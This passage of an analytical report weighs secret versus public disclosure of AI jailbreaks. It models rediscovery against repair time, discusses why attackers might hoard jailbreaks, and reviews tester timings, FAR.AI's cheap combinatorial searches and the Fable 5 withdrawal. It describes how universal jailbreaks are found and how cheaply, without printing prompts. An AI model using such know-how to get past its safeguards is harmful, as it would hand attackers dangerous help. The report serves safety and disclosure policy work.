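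VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. This suggests that publication alone rarely leads to an attack, but it doesn't show that publication is harmless. Attackers need only a few useful flaws, and patches may have fixed many of the others before anyone tried them. The period was also short, since CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that the major AI systems for finding flaws started only in April and May.

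### From software flaws to jailbreaks

Evidence from software security shows that some attackers learn from publications, while others already have the details. Reporting a gap privately can therefore keep the details from some attackers, but it doesn't guarantee that none of them know. This evidence is relevant to AI safeguards because many of the people who want to misuse AI are the same kind of attackers.

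These numbers don't carry over to jailbreaks. A public record of a software flaw often describes the problem without explaining how to exploit it, so an attacker still has work to do. A published jailbreak may only need to be copied, which could make the interval much shorter than 2 to 5 days. But a jailbreak only gives an attacker the model's help. Someone who wants to break into a company still has to carry out the attack, and someone who wants to build a biological weapon may need months in a laboratory. During that time, the developer might repair the gap and cut off further help.

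The same data would also be harder to collect for jailbreaks. A firm's detection system can recognize an attempt to exploit a particular software flaw, which is how Mitra and Ransbotham got their 2.4 billion alerts. The victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell that the attacker used a jailbroken model, let alone which jailbreak. The model's developer might find out from its own records, but it has little reason to publish a count. So nobody outside the companies can say what share of published jailbreaks attackers use, or how many they were using before a tester reported them.

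## How much delay secrecy can buy: a worked calculation

A developer that keeps a safeguard gap secret is trying to repair it before attackers learn how to exploit it. Critics of secrecy expect attackers to learn first in most cases, while supporters expect the developer to finish the repair in time. We can estimate how much time secrecy gains by guessing how fast each side moves.

### Repair against rediscovery

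Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in a hosted model and tells only the developer, who needs T days to fix it. In the meantime, a hostile party may get the technique through rediscovery or a leak. Let r be the daily rate at which this happens, assumed constant. If r is 0.01, a hostile party will take 100 days on average (1/r) to get the technique.

The chance that the technique is still secret after t days is e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole period until the repair, which means integrating it from 0 to T, gives the expected protected time. This is the average number of days on which the gap is open but no attacker has the technique:

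protected time = (1 − e^(−rT))/r

The rest of the repair time is exposure:

exposure under secrecy = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

If the tester publishes instead, and attackers act at once, exposure is the whole repair time.

The table shows four cases, using illustrative inputs rather than estimates. The calculation assumes that the developer repairs the gap 14 days after publication, if a repair is possible.

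| Case | Average time to rediscovery | Repair time under secrecy | Protected time | Exposure under secrecy | Exposure after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rediscovery, quick repair | 100 days | 14 days | 13.1 days | 0.9 days | 14 days |
| Fast rediscovery, quick repair | 2 days | 14 days | 2.0 days | 12.0 days | 14 days |
| Slow rediscovery, late repair | 100 days | 90 days | 59.3 days | 30.7 days | 14 days |
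| Slow rediscovery, no repair | 100 days | never | 100 days | begins after 100 days, never ends | begins at once, never ends |

Secrecy works very well when rediscovery is slow and the repair is quick. The developer finishes the repair first 87% of the time, and otherwise attackers have the technique for about a week before it is fixed. Halving the repair time from 14 days to 7 cuts exposure by about three quarters, because attackers have less time both to find the technique and to use it.

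If attackers rediscover a jailbreak after two days, keeping it secret achieves almost nothing. Rediscovery could be that fast. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, both well under two days. But those are times for finding any jailbreak, and finding the same one again could take much longer.

Critics worry about the late-repair case. Attackers are as slow as in the first row of the table, but the developer feels no pressure and takes 90 days, so people are exposed for longer than if the tester had published. At the 100-day rate, secrecy shortens exposure if the repair takes less than about 58 days. At the 2-day rate, the limit is about 16 days, so a delay of just over two days removes the benefit.

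If no repair is possible, secrecy only delays attackers, by 100 days on average. Half the time, the secret is out within 69 days. The delay is useful only if someone uses it, such as to withdraw the dangerous ability or warn likely targets.

### What changes the numbers

Attackers may not act at once, although those who exploit software flaws are often quick. In the dataset that *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses, the median time from disclosure to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 0 in 2025–2026. The latest median is 0 partly because times are rounded to whole days.

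If attackers needed five days to start using a published jailbreak, exposure after publication would be 9 days instead of 14, and the advantage of secrecy in the best case would shrink from 13 days to 8. It would shrink further if attackers used only one in ten published jailbreaks, because average exposure after publication would then be 1.4 days, hardly more than the 0.9 days under secrecy. But this comparison somewhat understates the advantage of secrecy, because it assumes that everyone who rediscovers a jailbreak uses it. Some won't, though someone who went looking for a jailbreak is probably more likely to use it than someone who happened to read about it.

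The calculation also treats all exposed days as equally harmful, but they aren't. After a rediscovery, one group may have the technique, while after publication everybody does. If a day of exposure after publication does three times as much harm as a day after a rediscovery, then 14 days after publication are worse than 31 days under secrecy, and publishing is no longer the better choice even in the late-repair case.

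However, an attacker may have had the technique before the tester found it. If the chance of that is one in four, secrecy protects about 10 days in the best case instead of 13, and average exposure rises from 0.9 days to 4.2. The true exposure would be longer, because it begins before the count starts. *When to Invest in Security* (2017) models defense in terms of how long protection holds and how long detection and reaction take. It cites data indicating that organizations fail to detect attacks for over 225 days on average.

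Sharing the technique with other developers raises the risk of a leak, but the loss of protected time can be small. If sharing doubles r, a hostile party gets the technique after 50 days on average, and with a 14-day repair, protected time falls from 13.1 days to 12.2. This is a good argument for telling rival developers whose models have the same gap, as long as they also repair it quickly.

### Weighting by capability gain

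How much a day of exposure matters depends on how much capability the jailbreak adds, so each result needs to be multiplied by a weight for that gain. The weights here, again illustrative, are 1 for a modest gain and 10 for a severe one. With slow rediscovery and a quick repair, secrecy is worth 13 points for a modest jailbreak and 131 for a severe one. With fast rediscovery, it is worth 2 points for a modest jailbreak and 20 for a severe one. Two days of protection against a severe jailbreak can therefore be worth more than 13 days against a modest one.

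The late repair scores about −17 or −167 because secrecy adds exposure in that case. Where no repair is possible, the 100-day postponement scores 100 or 1,000 points, but only if the gain stays the same while the secret lasts. If other tools come to offer attackers the same ability in the meantime, they will no longer need the secret by the time they learn it.

If the gain is zero, so are all these scores. Otherwise, a higher gain makes the choice of policy matter more but doesn't directly change which policy is better. It may change that indirectly through r, because attackers presumably search hardest for the jailbreaks that would help them most. Jailbreaks with a high gain may therefore also have a high r, which would make secrecy least reliable where people most want it to work.

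### Why an attacker might wait

So far, attackers have used jailbreaks as soon as they had them. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that some would do better to wait. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, so if a more capable model is coming, an attacker might prefer to save the jailbreak for that.

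A jailbreak may stop working before it is used, because someone else may report it, the developer may improve its classifiers, or the technique may not work on later models. The post describes this risk with a half-life, h. The chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, so after a delay of Δ months it is 2^(−Δ/h).

The reward for waiting depends on τ, the number of months in which model capability doubles. The post assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value. A jailbreak that would bring in $100 today would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The value of a working jailbreak is therefore 1 + Δ/τ, and the expected value of waiting is

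U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The attacker wants the delay that makes U as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + Δ/τ = h/(τ ln 2), so the best delay is

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if that is negative. The term h/ln 2 is the average lifetime of an unused jailbreak. An attacker should therefore wait if the jailbreak lasts longer on average than capability takes to double, and the best delay is the difference between the two.

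For τ the post takes roughly 4.3 months from METR's measurements of time horizons. As explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. With that value of τ, waiting pays once h exceeds about 3 months:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
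|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

These results agree with the post's own conclusion that, at the current doubling time, an attacker might hold a jailbreak for months or years. But with a half-life of six months, waiting adds only about a fifth to the expected value, and an attacker who needs money now might not bother. A jailbreak with an average lifetime of 100 days, the slow rate in the repair calculation, isn't worth saving at all. (The two rates describe different risks. One is the risk that attackers learn what the developer knows, and the other is roughly the reverse.)

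### What public jailbreaks leave out

If some attackers are saving their best jailbreaks, the attacks researchers can observe are weaker than the ones attackers could carry out. Developers who judge their safeguards by the observed attacks will overestimate how strong those safeguards are. For software, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) similarly warns against treating public data on attacks as a complete record of the flaws that people privately exploit.

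Another reason, according to the post, is that some groups have all the skills to build strong jailbreaks but haven't tried, because today's models aren't useful enough to them. They may start when the models improve. This seems at least as plausible as secret stockpiles, and it would have the same effect on the evidence.

Attackers may hoard jailbreaks, so a developer can't conclude from an absence of attacks that nobody else knows about a gap. But a jailbreak does no harm while the attacker waits, and a developer who repairs the gap in that time makes it useless. Announcing that a fix is coming in two weeks could make things worse, because the attacker would then have no reason to wait. So there can be a case for keeping even the existence of a gap secret until it is repaired.

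### Would attackers really wait?

An older model makes hoarding look less likely for ordinary criminals. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use a secret software flaw it has stockpiled. It distinguishes a flaw's persistence, the chance that it survives another year unused, from its stealth, the chance that it survives being used.

In their example, the stakes each year are set by a die roll from 1 to 6, and using the flaw halves its chance of surviving. If an unused flaw has only a 10% chance of surviving, the attacker should use it whatever the stakes. If an unused flaw is certain to survive, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. Waiting makes sense when using the flaw is likely to expose it, an unused flaw lasts, and rare occasions matter far more than the rest. When the stakes are constant, as they are for criminals who profit from stolen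 credit card data, the best policy is to start using the flaw at once and continue for as long as possible. Paulson and Griffin later offered a rival model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* because some of these quantities are hard to measure, as h is.

The blog post doesn't account for stealth. It compares using a jailbreak once now with using it once later, but an attacker who can use it undetected for months gives up little by starting today. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks that exploit secret software flaws. Jailbreaks of hosted models are probably less stealthy, since the developer can read the requests. Better monitoring reduces stealth further, which gives attackers more reason to save their best techniques for later.

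The assumption about value is the weakest part of the post, which says it may be wrong in either direction. If value doubled with every doubling of capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait forever, which is absurd. If value stopped growing, there would be no reason to wait. If freely downloadable models improve as quickly, the extra value of a jailbroken hosted model may hardly grow, leaving the stakes roughly constant after all.

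The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would shift the best delay by less than two weeks. It is much less clear that each doubling of the time horizon means the same thing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

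Progress on real work may also be slower than on METR's tasks, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. If the doubling time that matters to attackers were twice as long, waiting would be worthwhile only for half-lives above 6 months, and the best delay for a 12-month half-life would fall from 13 months to under 9.

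In August 2026 the security group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' own machines. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* reports that the attackers had mostly got past safeguards by simple means, and that Talos found nothing sophisticated. Attackers who succeed this easily don't need a stockpile of jailbreaks. But an attacker with a better jailbreak would have no reason to risk exposing it while simple ones still work, and the most careful attackers are presumably the least likely to have their logs recovered.

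The post also assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack. It notes that this may be false for some models, since new ones are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. Where developers don't repair gaps, attackers lose nothing by using a jailbreak immediately, and any delay from secrecy doesn't lead to a repair.

### Where the two sides disagree

The argument over secrecy depends on how quickly others rediscover a jailbreak, how long it takes to repair, how much it adds to what attackers can do, and how secrecy affects the repair time. Critics of secrecy expect faster rediscovery and slower, less complete repairs than its supporters do. The two sides may differ on how much jailbreaks help attackers only because they have different jailbreaks in mind.

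The effect of secrecy on repair time is easy to overlook because T looks like a fixed number in the formula. It is also the hardest effect to measure, because nobody can observe the same company fixing the same gap both privately and publicly. At the 100-day rate, a developer that would need 14 days to fix a gap after publication can take up to four times as long in private before secrecy does more harm than good.

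## How soon others find the same jailbreak

Keeping a jailbreak secret helps only until an attacker finds it or another that works as well. Professional testers have started to publish how many hours or dollars they need to find a jailbreak. For the models they had tested by the summer of 2026, skilled people mostly needed hours rather than weeks, and for some models a cheap automated search was enough. There is little direct evidence on whether two people who search separately will find the *same* jailbreak, so people tend to borrow figures from software security.

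### How long experts need

The best-known times for finding a jailbreak come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute, a British government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's rules. By the time of the report, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

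The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described comes from two of these tests, both on biological misuse. But in the 10-minute test the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while in the 7-hour test the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

This is some evidence for secrecy, because the expert would presumably have needed more than 10 minutes if nobody had published the weakness. We can't say how much more, because the later model also had better safeguards. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, and novices gain the most from a published jailbreak.

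The times also depend a lot on the subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Sometimes the model answered a harmful request without a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute thinks the differences come mostly from how much work a company has put into its defenses. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, since general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

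Later tests gave similar times. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out on its own.

OpenAI then put much more effort into testing GPT-5.6. It used over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and four private testing organizations worked on the model for more than a month. The institute tested the model in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards as the results came in. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and these jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model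 worse at hacking. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Unlike an attacker with an ordinary account, these testers could read the reasoning of the AI system that screens conversations, knew the exact wording of its policies and saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An equally skilled attacker without this access would probably need longer. OpenAI believes this kind of access let its private testers search for weak points far more systematically. If so, keeping a safeguard's design secret slows the search for jailbreaks, though whether to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret is a separate question.

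GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, looks harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family. The gain was larger for the most severe biology requests, where the share of a static set of jailbreaks that the model resisted rose from about 10% to 98%. Static tests mostly show that jailbreaks OpenAI already has no longer work, and are weaker evidence of how long it takes to find a new one.

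Four private organizations looked for new jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in its system card for the model that none of them found one that got past the safeguards while leaving the model competent enough to meet OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's own searchers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company put mitigations in place. Inside access may have helped them find jailbreaks that four capable outside teams missed, which would support the case for secrecy. But OpenAI may have closed those gaps before the outside teams looked, and the jailbreaks it found may not have met the standard it set for those teams.

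The British AI Security Institute's most recent report on the GPT-6 generation, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026), doesn't measure how long it takes to jailbreak the models. The testers worked with the cyber safeguards disabled and wanted to know whether the models could break into a well-designed company network.

### What a cheap search finds

A government team in direct contact with the developer isn't much like a typical attacker. The nonprofit FAR.AI has tried to measure what someone could do with mostly public material and a modest budget. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, public code and online communities. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts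 had put together.

They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They tested the flagship models of four companies in the week of July 13, 2026:

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
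|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with more than three quarters of those the experts chose. The experts hadn't tailored their combinations to any particular model, so they could probably have done better.

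According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not its market price. An attacker would first have to build similar tools and might lose accounts. But $58 is the cost of random search, and a skilled attacker should need fewer attempts.

Finding no universal jailbreak in a random search doesn't show that none exists. If about 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. For example, their combinations didn't produce a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but the British institute found one in only six hours. Six hours of a specialist's time should cost much less than $14,000, so an attacker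 who could hire one wouldn't bother with random search.

Still, a mechanical search can break one model for $58 while another needs a specialist, so secrecy is worth least where safeguards are weakest. If someone finds a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and keeps it secret, an attacker can find a different one for about $24, by FAR.AI's estimate for that domain, so the secrecy protects hardly anyone. A universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would save an attacker much more, so its finder has a much better reason to keep it private.

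How soon others find the same jailbreak can vary by domain, even within one model. The expert-chosen combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, although the newer model was at least about as vulnerable as the older one in the other four domains. Someone who finds a biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 therefore has more reason to keep it secret than someone who finds a cyber jailbreak for it.

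Attackers can also switch models, so a secret about Claude is worth little if Grok would give them the same help.

### Some jailbreak or the same one

All of these times and prices are for finding *a* jailbreak, which can be far easier than rediscovering a particular one.

Using FAR.AI's numbers, suppose two people each try 1,000 of the 100 million combinations on Grok 4.5, chosen uniformly at random, and one of them finds 63 universal jailbreaks. The chance that the other person tries any of those 63 is about 63 × 1,000 / 100,000,000, or 1 in 1,600. But that person is practically certain to find some universal jailbreak. So secrecy could be nearly useless even if people almost never rediscover the same jailbreak.

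That example is a bit unfair, because it treats two combinations as different even if they exploit the same weakness. Timm and colleagues expected public jailbreaks to work less well when copied word for word, because developers block the exact versions that circulate widely. The underlying mechanism carries over in a new form. It seems more sensible to say that two people have found the same jailbreak if they have found the same weakness.

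By that standard, there may be a lot of rediscovery. The experts and the random search had the most success with the same models and in the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts sharpened attacks on weak points the random search had already exposed, rather than finding new ones. But both used the same 67 building blocks, so some of this overlap was to be expected.

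Which rate matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to publish a jailbreak needs to know how soon attackers would have any jailbreak good enough for their purposes, because it makes no difference to victims whether it's the same one. A developer who has just fixed a gap and wants to know whether anyone exploited it before the fix needs the rate for that particular gap. The delay calculation used the rate for one particular technique, so it overstates the value of secrecy wherever substitutes are easy to find.

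We can estimate how many jailbreaks a model has from the overlap between two searches, much as biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose two teams each find 10 jailbreaks, and 5 are the same. Each team found half of the other's jailbreaks, which suggests that each found about half of all of them, so there are probably about 20 in total (10 × 10 / 5). If only 1 is the same, the estimate is 100, and a similar search has only about a 1 in 10 chance of finding any given jailbreak.

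The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. In practice some are easier than others, and several teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the estimated total will usually be too low. But even a rough estimate would be better than what we have now. OpenAI is in a good position to produce one, because four private organizations and the British institute looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, and OpenAI also ran its own automated search. Its account of the outside testing doesn't include the number of techniques that more than one team found. OpenAI could presumably publish that number without helping attackers much, because it wouldn't reveal the techniques themselves.

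### What happened when many people tried

In the early days of chatbots, people mostly got the same jailbreak by copying it. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on sites such as Reddit and Discord between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts by similarity into 131 groups, so many were variations on each other, and identified 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

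Five of the jailbreak prompts worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. If a jailbreak still works eight months after someone posts it, attackers can copy it instead of rediscovering it, so there is little point in the next finder keeping it secret. Safeguards have improved so much since then that this result is mainly of historical interest.

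An experiment Anthropic ran in February 2025 comes closer to measuring independent discovery. Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a Claude model protected by new safety classifiers. Participants had to get the model to answer questions about chemical weapons at eight levels. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the model within about a week, spending an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

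Both sides of the argument can use this result. Only one of the 339 participants had a clearly universal jailbreak, so if that person had reported it privately, it might well have stayed secret until the end of the week. But three other people got through all the levels without it, and an attacker who only wanted those eight answers could have done the same.

The challenge also shows how much skill matters. Its participants spent about 3,700 hours in total to find one universal jailbreak, while an expert at the British institute needed just over 7 hours to find one for a different model. To convert these hours into days, we have to guess how many people are searching. If 100 amateurs like those in the challenge each spent an hour a day, they would need about 37 days to find one. A single expert working an hour a day would need about a week. These estimates are very rough because each rests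 on one success, and attackers don't report how many of them are trying or how skilled they are.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Security researchers have argued for years about how often different people find the same software flaw, because intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so they can use them. This secrecy does little harm unless others often find the same flaws, in which case it leaves everyone who uses the software exposed to attack.

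*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined about 200 exploits for software flaws that their owners had kept secret. It estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for almost seven years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher estimate, that 15 to 20% of software flaws are found by someone else within a year. The estimate is based on how often different people reported the same flaw, in a set of more than 4,000 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and the Android operating system.

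The difference isn't very surprising, because Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed anyone who found a flaw and used it quietly. People who collect flaws for long-term use also probably prefer hard-to-find ones. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were examining at the same time, often for a reward. Jailbreaks for a popular chatbot resemble the flaws in those products in that many people are looking for them, but a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model might be more like the flaws in the RAND collection.

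Spread evenly over a year, 5.7% means about a 0.2% chance that someone else finds a given flaw in any two weeks, and 20% means a little under 1%. If others found jailbreaks at either rate, a developer who kept one secret during a two-week repair would almost always finish before anyone else found the same gap.

These rates may not apply to jailbreaks, for two reasons. First, they measure how often people find the same flaw. Someone who wants to break into a computer has to find a flaw in the software it runs, but someone who wants help from a chatbot may have dozens of jailbreaks and several chatbots to choose from. Second, the estimates are from 2017, when people found most flaws by hand or with much simpler tools than today's.

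AI seems to have made it more common for several people to find the same software bug. The developers of Samba, a widely used program for sharing files over a network, reported in 2026 that about a third of valid security bugs now reach them more than once. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the older estimates, which were yearly rates. But we would expect repeated reports if many people are using similar AI models to search the same code, because similar models will tend to find similar mistakes.

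Results on HoF-Bench, a set of 95 known flaws for testing AI models, also suggest that others can rediscover a flaw. Publicly available models found 84 of the 95 (88%). This may overstate their ability, because they may have seen descriptions of the flaws in training, and because a flaw is easier to find when you know there is one. Even allowing generously for both, it would be unwise to assume that a flaw will stay secret for seven years just because it took an expert to find it the first time.

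The same could happen with jailbreaks as more people use AI to search for them. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and GPT-Red learns new strategies from practice. If attackers build similar tools, those tools may converge on the same weak points faster than human hackers would. For now, cost is probably an obstacle. At a dollar per hour, the computing time OpenAI used to search GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks automatically would cost $700,000. An attacker could probably spend less, because they need only one jailbreak and OpenAI was trying to find as many as it could.

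### Honest finders and attackers

Nearly all of these figures come from contracted testers, academics, participants in a public challenge, or volunteers who report bugs, rather than from attackers. It isn't clear whether attackers find the same jailbreaks faster or slower.

Attackers have some disadvantages. They can't see how the classifiers labeled their last attempt, the developer may ban them, and the best of them can often earn good money working for defenders instead. Judging by the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, many also don't search very hard. But attackers can take as long as they like, and they can keep using a jailbreak that an honest tester would have reported.

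When an honest finder rediscovers a gap, it usually hurts no one. The developer gets a duplicate report, which is a useful warning that the gap is easy to find. If a third of gaps have more than one finder, and one in ten of the additional finders is hostile, only about 3% of gaps would reach an attacker this way. The one in ten is a guess, and we can't estimate the real share from duplicate reports because attackers don't report what they find.

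If several honest finders report the same jailbreak to a developer within days, the developer should assume that attackers have it too, and secrecy is then a poor reason to delay a warning. If one specialist found it after weeks of work and nobody else has come close, keeping the details private during the repair is more reasonable. Neither inference is safe if attackers search where honest people don't, for example in languages that few testers speak.

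A case from outside AI safeguards shows how quickly the best-equipped finders can make similar discoveries. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

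They also didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so this may not strictly be a rediscovery. But if two companies with models of similar strength both found such weaknesses, others may do so once their models are as good, and may be less careful about whom they tell. How long the secret lasts will then depend more on how far behind competitors are than on how discreet Anthropic and OpenAI are.

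## Whether a reported gap can be closed in time

Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed makes sense only if someone is working on a fix and the fix will help. Skilled people can often find a new jailbreak within hours, so a developer that blocks only the one reported to it may gain very little. Blocking a wider range of jailbreaks takes longer and interferes with more legitimate use.

### From one prompt to the underlying weakness

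The quickest repair is to block the reported prompt. This rarely blocks honest requests, because few honest users type the same thing. It also stops few attackers, because the mechanism behind a blocked prompt still works when the prompt is reworded, as FAR.AI noted.

A developer can instead retrain a safety classifier on many examples of the technique, so that it recognizes the whole family of jailbreaks that use it. The classifier can learn to block a jailbreak that relies on strange formatting while blocking few legitimate requests. But if the jailbreak looks like an ordinary request, the classifier will also block people who really are making that request.

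To remove the underlying weakness, a developer would have to train the model to refuse reliably, however someone phrases the request. Anthropic suspects that no company can do this perfectly today. A developer could instead remove the dangerous ability, but honest users would lose it too, and in cybersecurity they need much the same skills as attackers.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier may get a user answers to requests within the margin, but nothing dangerous. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model, which had a clear drawback even before anyone reported a gap. Independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts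 or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

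On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and didn't explain the threat.

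The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic was to blame for the order. According to The Hacker News, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak that a trusted partner had reported. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic told the administration that the jailbreak was fairly simple and didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

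These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic seems to have seen no need to rush a repair because it thought there was little to fix. It isn't clear when the company first heard of the jailbreak, so it may have had days to respond or only hours. The jailbreak also may not have been the government's only reason. The Hacker News cites a Semafor report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access, which a better classifier might not have prevented.

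### The new classifier

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the reported behavior. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and hands the request to Opus 4.8.

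About 19 days passed between Amazon's call and the end of the controls, but this is only an upper limit on the time the repair took. Training the classifier may have taken much less time, because Anthropic was also negotiating. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic reportedly recorded promises to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

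Two outside parties have examined the fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both are "extraordinarily strong." This is reassuring about the new classifier, but it also suggests that replacing the old one was less urgent. Amazon's team of AI testers helped Anthropic improve the safeguards, and AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* endorses the result. Amazon's approval is a good sign because it found the gap, but it also sells access to Fable 5, and its statement gives no test results.

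The 99% figure covers one technique, not its variants. Even for that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on those successes being useless to attackers, and on its monitoring to detect anyone who tries that often.

### What the repair cost honest users

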